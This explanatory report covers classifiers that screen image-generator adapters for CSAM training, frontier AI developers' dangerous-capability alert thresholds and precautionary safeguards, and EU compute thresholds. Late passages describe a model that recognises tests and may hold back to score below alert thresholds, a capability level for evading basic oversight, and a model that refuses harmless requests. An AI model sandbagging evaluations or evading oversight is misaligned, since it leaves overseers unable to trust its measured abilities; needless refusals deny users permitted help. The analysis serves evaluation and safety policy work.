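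Real uploads were harder to classify, and both classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.92 on 493 ordinary and 525 adult-content adapters from CivitAI. People who made the adult-content adapters tended to use different training settings, and the rival classifier had relied on traces of those settings. When the researchers removed the traces, the rival's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

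### Recall and false alarms on harmful adapters

For the main test, the researchers collected about 1,000 ordinary and adult-content adapters from CivitAI. Authorised organisations held the CSAM-specialised adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. The three base models range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

| Base model | Harmful adapters caught | Lowest plausible recall | Ordinary adapters flagged | Adult-content adapters flagged |
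|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 of 18 | 85% | under 1% | 2–4% |
| Middle | 34 of 34 | 92% | under 1% | 2–4% |
| Largest | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The third column is a 95% confidence limit. If the true recall on the smallest model were 85%, the classifier would still catch all 18 harmful adapters about one time in 20. Pooling the three samples would give a limit of nearly 98%, but each base model has its own classifier, so one classifier's success is weak evidence about the others.

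The limits also assume that the harmful adapters are independent and typical. If one person made several of them, the sample is effectively smaller. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the adapters' sources and verification methods to avoid helping people find them, so outsiders can't check how varied the adapters are. The researchers describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in use.

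The paper's text and one of its captions seem to disagree about which class of benign adapters causes more false alarms. The text gives the highest rate as 4.21%, for ordinary adapters on the largest model. The caption gives 2–4% for adult-content adapters and under 1% for ordinary ones, but it mentions ordinary adapters only on the two smaller models. The text and caption can both be true if ordinary adapters have the higher rate only on the largest model, as in the table. The caption would also fit if the text had accidentally swapped the two classes' rates for that model, so their ranking there is less certain than the overall size of the rates.

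The largest model's higher rate for ordinary adapters may be due to the researchers using only four noise samples per adapter for that model, instead of 512, because of computing and security limits. The rates are also imprecise. If the benign sample was about half ordinary and half adult-content, 4.21% represents about 20 adapters, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 6%.

### Wrong labels among the benign adapters

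Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Suriyakumar and colleagues think the classifier was wrong to flag the ordinary adapters, but they suspect that some of the flagged adult-content adapters were trained on data that included CSAM. They recommend further inspection.

Even a few such cases would change the results. On the largest model, the published false-positive rate of 1.90% for adult-content adapters corresponds to about ten adapters, again assuming the sample was evenly divided. If five of those ten were harmful, the false-positive rate for that class would be about half the published one, and about 1% of the adult-content adapters would be harmful.

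Contamination could also hide misses. If a harmful adapter was labeled adult-content and the classifier gave it the same label, the miss would count as a correct result. Full recall on the confirmed cases therefore does not rule out misses among the supposedly benign ones.

The researchers' sampling method probably left out many doubtful cases. They took ordinary adapters from a version of CivitAI for general audiences and checked the sample pictures and descriptions for sexual content. They found adult-content adapters by searching for sexual keywords, and required at least one explicit sample picture. An adapter with a vague description and no clear pictures might fit neither group, but a platform would still have to screen it.

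### Precision if one adapter in 1,000 is harmful

Nobody knows the base rate on a real platform. Suppose it is 0.1%, as on the invented platform, and that the classifier catches all 100 harmful adapters among 100,000 uploads. Bayes' rule then gives these results for different false-positive rates:

| Benign adapters flagged | Source of the rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | upper limit for ordinary adapters, two smaller models | 999 | 9% |
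| 1.90% | adult-content adapters, largest model | 1,898 | 5% |
| 4.21% | ordinary adapters, largest model | 4,206 | 2% |

These precisions are much higher than the 0.3% of the invented platform's original test. A team that can do 2,400 reviews a month could handle the alerts in the first two rows but not the third. The largest model's rates may matter most in practice, because its family accounted for 69% of the adapters with a known base model in the survey by Africa and colleagues. The other two models' families accounted for 19% and 4%.

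Uncertainty about recall makes little difference. At a recall of 85%, precision in the first row falls only from 9% to 8%.

The missing hard negatives could make a much bigger difference. The trial has no separate class for lawful adapters that depict children. If 2,000 of the 100,000 uploads were such adapters and the classifier flagged half of them, precision in the first row would fall from 9% to 5%. The classifier might flag almost none of them or well over half, and there is no way to tell from the published results.

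The researchers also did not choose an alert threshold by weighing missed harmful adapters against needless reviews. Their classifier gives each adapter its most probable label, which treats all errors as equally bad. They trained it on a sample in which up to about 7% of adapters were harmful. If its probabilities are accurate for that sample, using the same rule at a base rate of 0.1% would treat a miss as no worse than a hundred or so needless reviews. A platform that considers a missed CSAM adapter far worse than that would need a lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms than the table shows.

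### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for evidence of hidden functions in an adapter's weights, without running the model. They did this because their survey of 63,288 adapters had shown that descriptions and training records reveal little. Even among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, only 22 combined two signs of a possible hidden function.

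An adapter changes the weights in many layers of the base model. In the simplest case, the change to one layer is

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

where *a* is the pattern in the layer's input that activates the adapter, *w* is what the adapter then adds to the output, and γ is the strength of the effect. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table of numbers into ranked components, recovers the direction of *w*. A real adapter's change is a sum of several such terms, but the largest carries most of the information about its subject. Africa and colleagues extract it from each relevant layer, join the results into one long list and give the list to a simple classifier. This needs no specialised chips, so a platform could run it on every upload far more easily than Gaussian probing.

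The researchers tested only adapters they had trained on harmless subjects, using the apparent age of the people depicted as a proxy for the child-related part of CSAM. In one set of 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces, the classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an average AUROC of 0.993. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task.

Weights worked better than probing for age and objects, but worse for birds, scenes and textures. On 860 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, the AUROC was 0.975 with weights, 0.986 with probing and up to 0.995 with both. The two methods therefore make partly different mistakes, as a useful second test should, but all the adapters were benign.

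Both research groups needed a separate classifier for each base model. When a new base model becomes popular, a platform would have to collect examples and train another classifier. For CSAM, the platform might have few or no confirmed examples to test that classifier on.

### What zero confident flags out of 627 means

Africa and colleagues also applied their age classifier to 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds, landscapes and textures. The classifier never gave any of the three age groups a probability above 0.7, the threshold for a confident flag. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.37, barely above the 0.33 that an even split would give.

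With no flags in 627 cases, the true flag rate for adapters like these is probably below 0.5%. This shows that the classifier seldom mistakes a bird or a landscape for a person of a particular age, which is useful because most uploads to a platform may have nothing to do with children. It does not give the false-positive rate of a screen for abuse.

The classifier is meant to recognise children, so a lawful adapter trained on children's faces should cross this threshold. Every adapter that it correctly identified as depicting a child in the trial was benign, and each would be a false alarm for a platform screening for abuse. If the 2,000 lawful child-subject adapters in the earlier example all crossed the threshold, precision would be at most about 5%, even if the classifier flagged no other benign uploads.

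Africa and colleagues describe adult-subject adapters as the hardest negatives, which is true for a classifier of age. For a CSAM screen, adapters that lawfully depict children are at least as hard, and a classifier cannot distinguish them from harmful adapters by age alone.

The trial also included 100 adapters of individual people whose ages the researchers had not recorded, and again the classifier flagged none with confidence. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that it responds to age, not just to faces. But a classifier that recognises age should be able to place many of these people in an age group. Its uncertainty may mean that it works less well on pictures unlike the synthetic faces it was trained on, in which case it might also miss children in such pictures. A separate test on birds gives some reason for this concern. A classifier trained on one collection of bird pictures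 recognised birds from another with an AUROC of only 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection it was trained on, compared with 0.96 when it was trained on both.

Another experiment used 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, with children making up 10% to 90% of the pictures. Although the classifier had not been trained on mixtures, its probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures and passed 50% when that share was about 55%. A 50% threshold would therefore mainly flag adapters trained mostly on pictures of children, and a lower one would also send more adult-subject adapters to review.

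These mixtures varied only in age and contained no sexual material, so the rising score does not show that the classifier would recognise a combination of the two. Africa and colleagues acknowledge this. Mai and colleagues say a proxy might mislead because models may represent the real material differently, and because offenders may customise models in ways that the substitutes do not reproduce.

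### Combining separate abilities

Kale and colleagues showed, using blonde hair and eyeglasses, that a model can produce a combination absent from its training data. This ability, called concept fusion, weakens the idea of preventing CSAM by removing one of its two component concepts from a base model's training data.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They filtered pictures of children out of the training data, but no automatic method found all of them, and the resulting models could still produce the combination. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a developer keeps the model's weights private and none when it publishes them. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting innocent subjects related to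 children, such as playgrounds.

Platforms therefore can't assume that a base model is incapable of producing CSAM. A screen for capability could also flag a large share of ordinary adult-content adapters, because someone could use them with a base model that can depict children. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoid this by screening for direct training on CSAM instead. According to Mai and colleagues, measuring what benign components can produce together is an unsolved problem.

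A platform might narrow the search by flagging only adapters that score highly for both sexual content and children, though neither trial tested this. The rule would probably exclude most adapters for storybook illustrations and many for adult content, but a platform would need real harmful adapters to measure how many of them it also missed.

### Capability and purpose in the law

Whether a tool is illegal usually depends on what somebody made it to do. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a British offence covering CSAM image generators, and Mai and colleagues explain that it applies to programs made with the intention of producing such material, not to every program capable of it. Texas prohibits AI systems whose developer or distributor has the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee covers tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota instead regulates what a service does, prohibiting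 services from letting users create nude images of identifiable people.

A positive result from either classifier would not prove an offence under a law about intention. Evidence that somebody trained an adapter on CSAM indicates its purpose much more directly than evidence that the adapter could contribute to such images. But Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either country that show how much evidence of specialisation a court would need. Investigators may also rely on how somebody advertised the adapter or what else was on a seized device.

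Countries also define the material differently. US federal law bans purely synthetic images only if they are obscene or depict an identifiable real child, while the law in England and Wales also covers some drawings and animations. The same adapter could therefore count as harmful in one country and lawful in another, which would change a classifier's measured false-positive rate.

CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, will require some online services to use automated tools to find previously unknown abuse images. Ofcom expects the duty to begin in early 2027 if Parliament approves. It is unclear how far rules about images apply to adapters. Ofcom's guidance treats data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph, but researchers have not established that anyone can reliably recover particular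 images from an adapter.

### The risk of censorship

Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. Deciding which abilities are unacceptable is partly a moral judgement.

Suriyakumar and colleagues' classifier sorts adapters into three classes, so a platform that installs it to find CSAM also gets a detector for lawful adult content. They suggest using it to correct misleading labels, which would help people who want to avoid such content. But a platform could also easily expand its screening, using the same results to restrict or remove lawful adult work without announcing a new policy.

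At the highest false-positive rate in the trial, a platform that automatically blocked every flagged adapter would block about 4,200 lawful adapters a month to stop 100 harmful ones. Human review would prevent many of those mistakes, but reviewers could not lawfully generate images to settle doubtful cases. They would have to rely on the adapter's description, sample pictures and training record, and on the account's history.

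### Authorised testing in the UK

In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the British government announced that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test whether models can produce CSAM. Regulations could give authorised testers a defence to specified offences, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025).

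According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police by the law firm DWF, the proposal became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the Crime and Policing Act, but only some of the Act's provisions came into force that June. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the testing defence, in section 111, was not yet operational. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes plans to consult on the conditions, which are meant to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. The United States has no comparable exemption.

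The defence could help with screening adapters as well as testing base models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that ministers will be able to let organisations possess CSAM image generators for purposes such as testing. An authorised organisation could run AISI's age classifier on real harmful adapters to measure the classifier's recall, or investigate the adult-content adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect are mislabelled. It could also compare both groups with lawful adapters that depict children, and measure the false-positive rate that neither trial reported.

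## What do AI developers do when most new models cross the threshold?

A developer that releases only a few models a year can cope with a threshold that most of them cross, because it can review every one. But if every model triggers an alert, the alerts no longer show which models need the closest attention. Google DeepMind has had this problem with its cyber evaluations since 2025. It has built harder tests, recalibrated another of its thresholds and kept safeguards on models that may not need them.

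### How Google DeepMind assesses a model

New frontier models get a full assessment. To decide whether a later version needs one too, Google looks at the model's size, origins and results on general benchmarks, and may run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

The full assessment relies on early-warning evaluations, which test a model against specific threats. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 50 challenges the company developed with an outside partner. They cover reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and staying hidden, and 12 are hard. The model can run commands, write programs and search the web.

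The model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counts as solving it. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Google varies the number of attempts with the model and the difficulty of the challenge, so two models' scores aren't strictly comparable. Counting a single success is still reasonable for an early warning, because an attacker can also keep trying.

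Google then compares the results with the alert threshold, which can depend on expert opinion as well as scores. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model built before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical capability level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer". Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google can't make that assumption about its successors and has to check each one directly against the critical capability level.

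The experts who review an alert can conclude that the model has reached the critical level, that it hasn't, or that they cannot rule it out. If they cannot rule it out, Google applies safeguards as a precaution. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. A company governance body has to accept the argument before the model is released.

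### The Gemini models that triggered alerts

Google's reports from 2025 and early 2026 describe five alerts from four models.

| Model | Domain | Evidence for the alert | Decision on the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber | 6 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Expert judgement of its technical knowledge | Undecided at release, later judged not reached |
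| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cyber | No score published, but stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached |

The first row shows the score Google later gave for the Gemini 2.5 models as a group. The lower score for Deep Think comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think solved fewer hard challenges than its predecessor but still met the alert threshold. Google doesn't give the threshold as a number, so it could be four challenges or fewer, or the experts could have relied on other results.

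All four models triggered the cyber alert, but neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered one for harmful manipulation or for automating AI research. The alerts therefore show that Google's models are closer to the company's critical level in cybersecurity than in those other fields, but they don't help distinguish one model from another.

It is debatable whether the cyber alerts were false alarms. They were if the test is meant to detect models already at the critical level. But Google's alert is meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment, and a warning about what may happen is hard to prove wrong. At least three assessments after the first alert found that the critical level had not been reached, which suggests the warning came early.

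By October 2026 the critical level seemed closer. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattack and biological information, according to Google's summary of its assessment, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This is weaker than being unable to rule out that the model has reached those levels. Google's statement is close to the definition of an alert, but Google responded by adding safeguards.

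### Tracked capability levels

In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels, which cover risks of significant but not severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels let the company assess and reduce a risk before it becomes critical.

One tracked level concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack that does significant harm. Another level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

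A tracked level is itself a level of danger, so a model that reaches one may need safeguards straight away, although Google doesn't require a safety case for it. An alert threshold signals that a danger may be close, and Google defines these thresholds only for the critical levels.

Google's 2025 framework already included an almost identical stealth level as an exploratory critical level, but had no explicit rules for deciding whether its risk was acceptable. It is now a tracked level, which ranks lower but has clearer consequences. Google must periodically reassess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

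Like the graded thresholds described earlier, these levels allow a milder response to a milder danger. They also require experts to make another judgment. Google gives no numerical boundary between significant and severe harm, so two careful reviewers could assign the same model to different levels.

### Precautionary safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also applied safeguards to models without establishing that the models were dangerous enough to need them. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

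Anthropic had made a similar decision that May. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. It had ruled this out for all of its earlier models.

A test meant to rule out a capability is informative mainly when models fail it. Google explains why in its account of multiple-choice exams on biology and chemistry. An attacker needs the knowledge in these exams but also needs much else, so a model that fails is less likely to be dangerous, while one that passes may or may not be. Once models start to pass, the developer has to find another way to show that they are safe, or assume that they are not.

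Treating a model as dangerous can be sensible even when it probably isn't. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, adding them is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Adding safeguards also lets the developer release the model without waiting for a study that could take months.

In August 2025, Google similarly released Deep Think with extra safeguards while it was still studying whether the model had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It later concluded that the model had not. All three companies made a precautionary decision about biological risk within about three months.

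Once every new model receives a precautionary label, readers can't use the label to tell a model that has probably crossed the threshold from one that its developer has not finished studying. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern at all three companies in 2026, with various dangers becoming harder to rule out as capabilities improve.

### How saturation makes an alert uninformative

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model will reach the critical level. If every model at that level and a fifth of the others cross the alert threshold, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance to about 21%. If all models cross, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 5%, so the developer learns nothing from the alert even though the test catches every dangerous model.

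Scores can remain informative for a while after alerts no longer are. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard challenges, a large improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models, which solved 6. But a later model can solve at most one more, so a slightly better model and a far better one could both score 12.

Easier challenges stop distinguishing between models sooner. On another set of cyber challenges, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy ones and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. Google had stopped using its other cyber evaluations by November 2025 because they added little information beyond the 50 challenges.

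### Building a harder test

Google expected its 12 hard challenges to become inadequate and built a more realistic set with help from the same outside partner. Each new challenge simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines it can now reach and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges.

The harder set served as a second test after Gemini 3 Pro triggered the alert on the old challenges. Its results on the harder set gave the reviewers a reason to conclude that it was below the critical level. The harder set also left room to measure improvement in later models.

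However, a test that every model fails separates models no better than one that they all pass. A model that almost completed several attacks and one that failed at the first step would both score zero. The test is also limited by having only 13 challenges. If these were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete about 20% of such attacks would still fail all 13 about one time in 20.

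The test also doesn't match the critical level, which Google defines by how much a model helps people who carry out high-impact attacks. A model may help a skilled attacker a great deal without being able to complete an attack alone. To try to account for this, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two specialists on each to estimate the cost of every stage. It also estimated how much of each stage AI could automate. Google used these estimates to help interpret the test results, but it published only the number of complete attacks, not how far the model got in each.

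### Moving the threshold

A developer can also raise the threshold, as Google's framework allows, or redefine what it measures. The clearest published case also involves a revised definition of the critical level.

In August 2025, Google's Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats because it had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios. The critical level at the time concerned help with scientific procedures that would substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google revised its framework in September to define the level by the additional severe harm expected in a set of reference scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert when Google tested it under the new rules.

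Gemini 3 Pro's biology knowledge was not obviously weaker than Deep Think's. It scored higher on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and about the same on an exam in solving laboratory problems with viruses. Google DeepMind argues that the new calibration better reflects real-world harm. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time gathering public information and left out details that an attacker would need.

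That is a good reason for a higher threshold, since knowledge that anyone can find online adds little danger. The change also made a later alert informative, because an alert that had stayed on from Deep Think onwards could not have shown any difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon.

The risk is that a developer redefines a threshold because its models keep crossing it. Google reported Deep Think's alert under the old rules and Gemini 3 Pro's result under the new ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to the rules. Retesting Deep Think under the new rules would have helped show this. Google limited the danger of a mistake by keeping its safeguards in this field after the alert ended.

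Some thresholds have to move because a cyberattack that is advanced today may be routine later. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls it "inherently difficult" to set clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk, because people keep discovering new flaws and repairing old ones.

Developers agree more about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging consensus on a threshold of "non-expert uplift", meaning specialised help that people without expertise could use to cause harm. Developers can agree on this definition without agreeing on which test score corresponds to it, and the Forum acknowledges that realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate.

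### Reviewing only models that have changed

A developer can ask whether a new model is materially more capable than one that has already had a full review, rather than whether it scores above a fixed line. This avoids repeating a review that would probably reach the same conclusion.

Google fully assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller models, and found that it reached no tracked or critical level. It then judged that the next version had no meaningful new capabilities, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. It made a similar argument in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, relying on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable. Comparing a new model with earlier ones can also lead to more testing. Google gave Deep Think a full evaluation because it differed so much from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models.

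Google compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. If each version were compared only with the one before, small improvements could add up unnoticed. Suppose that every version scores 4 points higher than the last and that a rise of 10 points triggers a review. Under Google's method, the third new version would trigger a review, with a rise of 12 points, whereas comparing each version with the one before would never trigger one.

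The remaining risk is that a model may improve at something dangerous without improving much overall. For example, more training on code might make a model much better at exploiting software flaws while hardly affecting its average score on general benchmarks. Short versions of the dangerous-capability tests could reveal this, but Google's framework says only that staff may run them.

### Relying on expert judgement

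Experts can consider things that a score leaves out. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard cyber challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Specialists read the records of these two attempts and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so they counted them. A rule that rejected all shortcuts would have given a score of 9 and probably underestimated the model.

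Experts can also stop a misleading result from deciding the outcome. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber tests, Google compared the ordinary model with its Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to reason. Deep Think did considerably worse after accounting for the cost of that computing, and showed no sign of greater ability even with a lot of it. Evaluators who assumed that more reasoning always makes a model more dangerous would have focused on the wrong version.

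Judgement is hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz argues that running many tests and then judging the results works if a company has a strong safety culture, but fails completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He considers the three main developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis because the science of measuring AI risk is still developing.

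A fixed rule would be easier to check but could force a bad decision. If Google had treated the cyber alert as proof of danger, it would have had to treat four successive models as if they had reached the critical level, even though the specialists who examined them judged otherwise. A developer could make expert judgement easier to check by stating before the tests what results would change its experts' minds.

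### Keeping safeguards on every model

If most new models cross the threshold, a developer can apply safeguards to all of them and use the tests to decide whether any model needs more. Google has partly done this by keeping its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model triggered the alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* also reports stronger safeguards across the fields that the framework covers, although the model reached none of the framework's levels.

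This approach makes a late or missed alert less harmful, because some safeguards are already in place. It also reduces the pressure on staff to decide exactly when a model crosses a threshold, which the tests may be too imprecise to show.

Safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a measure of following instructions while remaining safe, and Google reported that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. Google didn't attribute this to the biological safeguards, so the result shows only that a more cautious model can be less useful. Virologists and security engineers would probably notice such refusals more than most people.

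Universal safeguards may also lead a company to neglect its tests, if staff assume the protection is adequate whatever a model can do. Safeguards that stop a novice may not stop an expert, and a much more capable model may need different ones. Safeguards also offer little protection if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

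### Testing more often to avoid late detection

By August 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the first cyber alert, Google was testing for cyber risks more often. More frequent tests reduce the time that a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. This delay is a central topic of *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han. Their mathematical model tracks dangerous capabilities over time and considers policies that take effect when the estimated danger crosses a threshold.

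Bova and colleagues simulate two ways for testing to fail. Testers can have a biased estimate of how dangerous AI systems are, or they can notice too late that a system has crossed the threshold. Both problems get worse when nobody knows how quickly capabilities will develop and when developers are competing.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows why the sensitivity of a test matters so much. Suppose that a model family crosses the critical level at a random moment between two tests, and that each later test has the same independent chance of detecting it. Then

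average delay = time between tests × (1 ÷ chance of detection − ½)

| Chance that each test detects the crossing | Average delay with tests every six months | Average delay with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 25% | 21 months | 10.5 months |

With a weak test, the average delay is much longer than the time between tests. Testing twice as often halves the delay, but only if each test has the same chance of finding the ability regardless of earlier misses. If the test contains no task that requires the ability, repeating it won't help. A growing ability, however, may become easier to detect, which would shorten the delays in the table.

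Bova and colleagues analyze underestimated danger and late warnings, but do not weigh these against false alarms. If delay were the only concern, the best threshold would be one that every model crosses, since it would catch every dangerous model at the first opportunity. But developers could not use that threshold to tell which models were dangerous.

Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that a safe model has crossed the critical level, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 59% with four tests over two years, and 83% with eight. A developer that wants earlier warnings therefore needs a good way to review them, or it will often add safeguards or delay a release unnecessarily.

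### Do the published results support the conclusions?

Critics complain that developers publish test results without explaining why the results show a model is safe. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz objected that Google gave only a quick summary of its frontier safety tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. He took the summary to mean that the model had reached several alert thresholds, though Google named only the one for cyberattack.

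The section of that summary on AI research reports Google's results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold but did not publish the threshold.

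A threshold above 1 could be justified because the tasks cover a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model could beat the human solutions and still be unable to replace a research team. But Google had earlier argued that because the tasks are narrow, a model with a low score was unlikely to speed up AI research. That argument is less reassuring about a model that beats the human solutions on average, and without knowing the threshold, readers can't tell how far below it the model is.

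Google also tested for manipulation by measuring whether talking to a model changed people's beliefs more than reading printed arguments did. The largest effect for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro was an odds ratio of 3.6. Google said this was below its alert threshold but didn't say what ratio would reach it. Readers can therefore check that the newer model was no more persuasive than the older one on this measure, but they can't check whether either was safe.

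Google DeepMind kept the threat scenarios behind Deep Think's biological assessment private to prevent misuse. A full account of which steps an attacker finds hardest, and which of those a model can help with, could help an attacker. That is a strong reason to keep the scenarios secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a numerical threshold on RE-Bench, whose tasks other researchers designed and described in public.

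Google also says that outside testers' findings on Gemini 3 Pro were consistent with its own. For chemical and biological risks, the testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but gave others little help and sometimes hindered them. This agreement makes it less likely that Google overlooked something obvious. But Google's report doesn't name most of these testers or include their full results, so readers depend on the company's summary.

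Google has since published much more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long. The company explained that responsible management of these risks "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". Mowshowitz welcomed the length but still found many scores he could not interpret. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with whichever earlier model made it look better.

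He also raised a problem that more detailed reporting can't solve. Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and the evidence on how this affects its results is mixed. If a model holds back when it recognises a test, its score may fall below the alert threshold even though its real ability is above it.

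## How do regulators choose triggers that also catch ordinary models?

A regulator oversees many companies and cannot test every model they release, so it needs a simple rule for deciding which developers must do the testing. The European Union bases its rule on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to apply, but it catches more ordinary models every year as training runs grow, and it misses specialised tools that need little computation.

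### Why regulators count computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes it as a useful first filter because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, and is easier to measure than the other things that go into a model. Regulators can also use it before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. Developers reserve computers long before training ends, so under the EU's AI Act they are expected to know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

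Training compute doesn't directly measure what a model learned. Better data or methods can make one model far more capable than another trained with the same compute. As methods improve, new models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so some now stay below a fixed threshold that equally capable older models crossed. Other companies can also make a model more capable after training by building software around it.

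Compute thresholds are especially poor at detecting harmful specialisation. Training an image adapter on illegal material takes far less compute than training its base model, so no practical threshold would separate that adapter from one trained on watercolour landscapes.

### The EU's line at 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the same threshold in the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments.

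Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to any model above the threshold unless its developer shows that they should not. They burden the developer of an ordinary model more than a short review would, which is a reason to set the threshold higher than a simple alert would need.

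A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of exceeding the compute threshold or learning that it has done so. It can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk, but the guidelines summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) require it to base its case on the model's capabilities. Compute is thus the first test, and the developer's capability tests can serve as the second.

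The ground for such a challenge, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, includes the word "exceptionally", which suits a threshold that few ordinary models cross. If most models above it were ordinary, successful challenges would have to become routine, and the AI Office would need enough experts to check them.

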